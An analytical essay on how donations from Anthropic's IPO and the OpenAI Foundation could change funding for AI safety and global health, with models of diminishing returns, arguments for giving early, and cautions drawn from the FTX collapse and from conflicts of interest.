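About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. The estimated match is 2.3 times the pledges, which implies that about two thirds of the pledged stock gets the three-for-one match. Most shareholders have agreed not to sell for up to 180 days after the listing, until 17 May 2027, though this lock-up could end sooner, after Anthropic reports first-quarter results. Many employees also can't give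 away most of their shares before the spring.

The founders' pledges are the least certain. Each founder has promised 80% of their shares, but nobody can enforce the pledges, and Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its listing documents. The founders have not settled the amounts, timing or recipients. Their lock-up lasts up to 365 days but could end earlier, after the third-quarter results, and they may be able to sell some shares after about 180 days.

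### The OpenAI Foundation and estimates of yearly giving

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. This makes it the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of its assets.

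The OpenAI Foundation now gives much faster. In eight months of 2026 it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Approvals at that pace would total $1.5 billion a year, only 0.9% of its assets at the end of 2025.

The best-known estimate of how much this wealth could add to yearly giving comes from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026). Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, added up three pools at May 2026 valuations: $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for its employees. If the donors aim to spend 10% of this $370 billion each year, they will give $37 billion. If both companies double in value and the donors aim for 15%, the figure rises to roughly $100 billion. Americans give about $600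 billion a year to charity.

The 10% is the most doubtful assumption. Ransohoff defends it by pointing out that foundations pay out an average of 5% to 9% of their assets a year, and donor-advised funds, accounts in which people set money aside for charity and choose the recipients later, pay out 20% to 25%. Nick Allardice of GiveDirectly, quoted in *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) by the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, replies that the very rich usually give about 1.2% of their assets a year. Geneva Global also cites the view that MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney are virtually the only major billionaires who have consistently given 10% or more.

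The Anthropic and OpenAI pools come to about $429 billion at the later prices, including the Public Benefit Fund. They would produce $43 billion a year at Ransohoff's rate and $5 billion at Allardice's. Even $5 billion is nearly twice what GiveWell and the AI safety funders together expect to give this year, but much of that money would go to other causes.

### What the new donors plan to fund

The Public Benefit Fund may do little for AI safety outside Anthropic. Anthropic explains in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that its safety research will stay in-house because the work also has commercial value. The fund might instead make large donations to traditional nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people. Anthropic's one detailed example is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

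Direct payments could resemble GiveDirectly's programme, but their value would depend on who received them. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, a dollar is worth about 100 times as much to one of GiveDirectly's recipients as to an average American.

Anthropic's other recent commitments don't mention global health. They include $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help those organizations use AI, and $50 million for nonprofits around San Francisco. It has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

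Founders and employees of AI companies are more likely to give to the two fields. Several have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which donations do the most good and has long supported both bed nets and AI safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give at least 10% of his income to effective charities, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that critics have recently revived a 2010 post about his own giving, in which he compared how bad adult and infant deaths are.

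Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, expects Anthropic's staff to support technical safety research, groups that test AI models, and political campaigns. It also expects some of their money to pay for bed nets and vaccines through advisers such as GiveWell. Other causes will compete for the money. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that at least one co-founder would soon give to a savings programme for American children.

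The OpenAI Foundation lists three priorities: using AI to find treatments and cures, making society more resilient to AI's risks, and helping communities benefit from AI. The first is mostly research, so it does not fill funding gaps in bed net campaigns. The second overlaps with AI safety, and in September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the foundation's board. The third includes $50 million for 163 American nonprofits exploring uses of AI (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

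None of these donors has published how they will divide their money between causes. Their stated interests suggest that AI safety will receive more of the new money than health delivery, at least relative to each field's present size.

### If both fields grow tenfold

Increasing both GiveWell's grants of about $1 billion and AI safety's $1.85 billion tenfold would take another $26 billion a year. That is about 60% of the new money if donors give 10% of their assets each year, and five times the new money if they give 1.2%. Tenfold growth is therefore a high estimate. If donors gave 1.2% and half of that went to these two fields in proportion to their size, both would roughly double.

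The table shows how growth would change M, the value of the next AI safety dollar divided by the value of the next health dollar. It uses η = 1 for AI safety and η = 0.375 for health.

| Scenario | Next health dollar, compared with today | Next AI safety dollar, compared with today | M, if it is 10 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fields double | 77% | 50% | 6.5 |
| Both grow tenfold | 42% | 10% | 2.4 |
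| Both grow tenfold, with cash transfers as a floor | 55% | 10% | 1.8 |

Without the floor, M falls about fourfold when both fields grow tenfold. A donor who puts M at 3 today should prefer AI safety now, but should prefer global health after that growth, when M would be about 0.7.

Cash transfers would stop the decline in the value of additional health funding about halfway to tenfold growth, when spending reached about $5 billion a year. Another $5 billion a year would go to cash. At that rate, GiveDirectly could give one transfer to every extremely poor household in Malawi, Mozambique and Rwanda in about two and a half years. After that, donors would need to find other places where cash does as much good, or accept a slightly lower value.

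Funding for the two fields may not grow equally. If AI safety funding grew tenfold while health funding only doubled, an M of 10 would fall to 1.3. M would fall further if money reached AI safety before the field had people to use it. With η = 2, a reasonable value for the short run, tenfold growth would cut the value of the next AI safety dollar to 1% of its current level, and M would drop from 10 to about 0.2.

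### Why expected money favours giving early

In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, argued that donors who share the interests of Anthropic's staff should give sooner. Suppose other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and someone has $200,000 to give. Giving it all now makes the budgets $1.2 million and $10 million, while splitting it evenly makes them $1.1 million and $10.1 million. The second $100,000 adds 9% to this year's budget or 1% to next year's.

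With logarithmic returns, that $100,000 does almost nine times as much good this year as next, and with η = 0.375 it does a little over twice as much. The argument for hurrying is therefore stronger in AI safety than in health, as long as the charity can use the money this year.

Waiting could do more good, because a donor can invest the money in the meantime and the expected new funding may never arrive. At 7% a year, $1 grows to $1.23 in three years. If both fields have grown tenfold by then, each dollar given will do 10% as much good as it would today in AI safety, and 55% as much in health. If they haven't grown, it will do as much good as it would today. Giving now therefore does more good on average if the chance of tenfold growth is above about 20% for AI safety, or about 41% for health. These thresholds would be lower if early gifts also helped grantees grow.

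Coefficient Giving used similar reasoning in July 2026 when it raised its 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion. It expected much more money for such programmes from Good Ventures and other donors. Its modelling suggests that health funders do the most good when they spread spending evenly over time, because the best opportunities get money every year. Saving a life costs less now than it will when more funders are competing for the same programmes. Early money also gives grantees time to grow.

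Another reason was Coefficient Giving's view that transformative AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world as a whole much richer and reduce the need for global health giving. Money saved for later might then arrive when fewer people need it. For example, if each year brings a 5% chance that the need disappears, money invested at 7% gains less than 2% a year in expected value, even before accounting for how other donors' giving reduces its value.

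Coefficient Giving calls this a secondary reason. Its leaders, Alexander Berger and Otis Reid, disagree about how soon such AI might arrive. A richer world might not end extreme poverty, since the poorest people may own nothing that AI makes more valuable and live under governments that gain little new tax revenue. The argument is stronger for donors who expect both rapid progress and wide sharing of the gains.

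Good Ventures has also long preferred to spend faster, and Coefficient Giving gave this preference more weight once it expected more money later. This reason would not apply to a donor without that preference.

### Building capacity before the money arrives

Money for AI safety could arrive several years before the people who would use it well. Anthropic's lock-ups end in 2027, but a tenfold increase in the number of research supervisors would take about seven and a half years at 36% annual growth, the rate in the earlier illustration, and more than ten years at 25%.

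In the earlier model of a field with $100 million and 100 experienced people, if funding grew to $1 billion with no new staff, the next $1 million would add only about 3% as much output as before the growth, while one more experienced person would add 3.3 times as much as before. A donor who expects such a surge should therefore pay now for things that take years to produce, such as a junior researcher's apprenticeship or the training of new grantmakers, of whom hundreds more might be needed.

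Capacity matters less in health because returns there fall more slowly as spending grows. Suppose each field triples the number of equally good areas it can fund by the time its spending has grown tenfold. The next dollar for AI safety would then be 30% as valuable as it is now, instead of 10%. The next dollar for health would be 64% as valuable, compared with 55% if donors relied on cash transfers. Tripling capacity would therefore make the next dollar three times as valuable in AI safety but only about 16% more valuable in health.

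But global health can build capacity faster. A charity can hire campaign managers within months, and a funder can pay for more staff so that a national malaria programme can run more campaigns at once. Much of this spending also protects people straight away. In AI safety, tripling the number of supervisors at 36% growth a year would take more than three and a half years, so some of the new money would arrive before then.

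Anthropic's employees could supply some of the missing judgement. AsiaOne reports that the company has 5,300 staff, so about 2,650 people take part in the donation programme. If current staff made all the pledges, participants would have an average of almost $29 million each to direct, including the match. Most of them are too busy to investigate grants full-time, but many know enough about AI to assess a technical project in their own area.

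The philosopher Leif Wenar, quoted by Transformer, would be enthusiastic about employees using their money to improve their own industry, because they know it better than anyone. Health donors need less specialist knowledge, since GiveWell does the research. A small team advising a few hundred new donors could therefore be valuable in AI safety, and it could start before the lock-ups end.

### Reasons for caution

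Charities have planned around a technology fortune before. The FTX Future Fund launched in early 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and soon became a major funder of work on catastrophic risks. FTX collapsed that November after Bankman-Fried committed fraud. Charities counting on promised grants lost them, and the people recovering FTX's assets tried to take back some of the money already paid.

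Unlike FTX, Anthropic sells a real product and has real revenue. Kaufman also points out that even if the AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations of legitimately earned shares. But a charity that has hired staff based on a pledge has much the same problem whether the money doesn't arrive because the donor committed fraud or because the share price fell.

Preparing for money that never comes can also leave a field with too many people. If the staff in the same model doubles from 100 to 200 in expectation of a surge, but funding stays at $100 million, the value of the next $1 million rises from 0.25 to 0.44, because money is scarcer relative to people. Funders can be much choosier, and some of the new staff lose their jobs. Donors who kept some money back could do a lot of good then. They could also reduce the risk in advance by training people in skills that other employers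 want, and by funding jobs in full instead of relying on a future donor to continue them.

The Public Benefit Fund was worth about $94 billion at the opening price of Anthropic's shares and $74 billion at the close of the third day of trading. The $20 billion difference is about 20 times what GiveWell expects to grant in 2026. Coefficient Giving warns that the future funding it expects depends on "extremely volatile assets" and may not appear.

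Existing funders may be exposed to the same shares. According to AsiaOne, Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit last year to avoid profiting personally. If that stake pays for some of Coefficient's future grants, a crash would hurt the largest current funder of AI safety along with the new donors. Coefficient supplies more than half of the field's known philanthropic funding. If it had to halve its giving and nobody replaced the money, the next dollar from another donor would be worth at least a third more, at η = 1. This is a reason for donors whose wealth doesn't depend on AI to keep some money in reserve.

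Even if the shares hold their value, charities may wait a long time for the money. Donor-advised funds have no yearly payout requirement, so employees can donate their shares to a fund and leave the money there. At the price on 23 November, their pledges and Anthropic's match come to about $70 billion. Paying out 20% in a year would give charities $14 billion, while paying out 2% would give them $1.4 billion. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund company Daffy, expects young AI workers to give quickly, but he also sells these funds to Anthropic's staff. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks AI donors may feel more urgency than earlier ones, though he notes that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes.

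Donors' ties to AI companies create a different problem. Some AI safety nonprofits check whether companies such as Anthropic manage their risks well, and they may be less willing to criticise a company whose employees fund them. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, has acknowledged that its employees could become major donors to groups that might review its safety claims. Anthropic's policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but a nonprofit can depend on employees' donations without owning shares.

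AI safety groups differ in how they treat money from AI companies and their staff. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety have no published policy on donations from AI company employees. Transformer expects little Anthropic money to reach groups such as PauseAI, which want companies to stop developing more powerful systems.

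The new money may therefore go mostly to one part of the field. Suppose half of AI safety's funding today goes to groups that would take Anthropic money and half to groups that would refuse it or never get it, and that an extra dollar now does equal good in either group. If the first group's funding grew tenfold while the second's stayed the same, then with η = 1 the next dollar would do ten times as much good in the second group. Donors without ties to AI companies would do best to look there first. Health donors rarely have such an advantage, because bed nets protect children equally well whoever pays for them.
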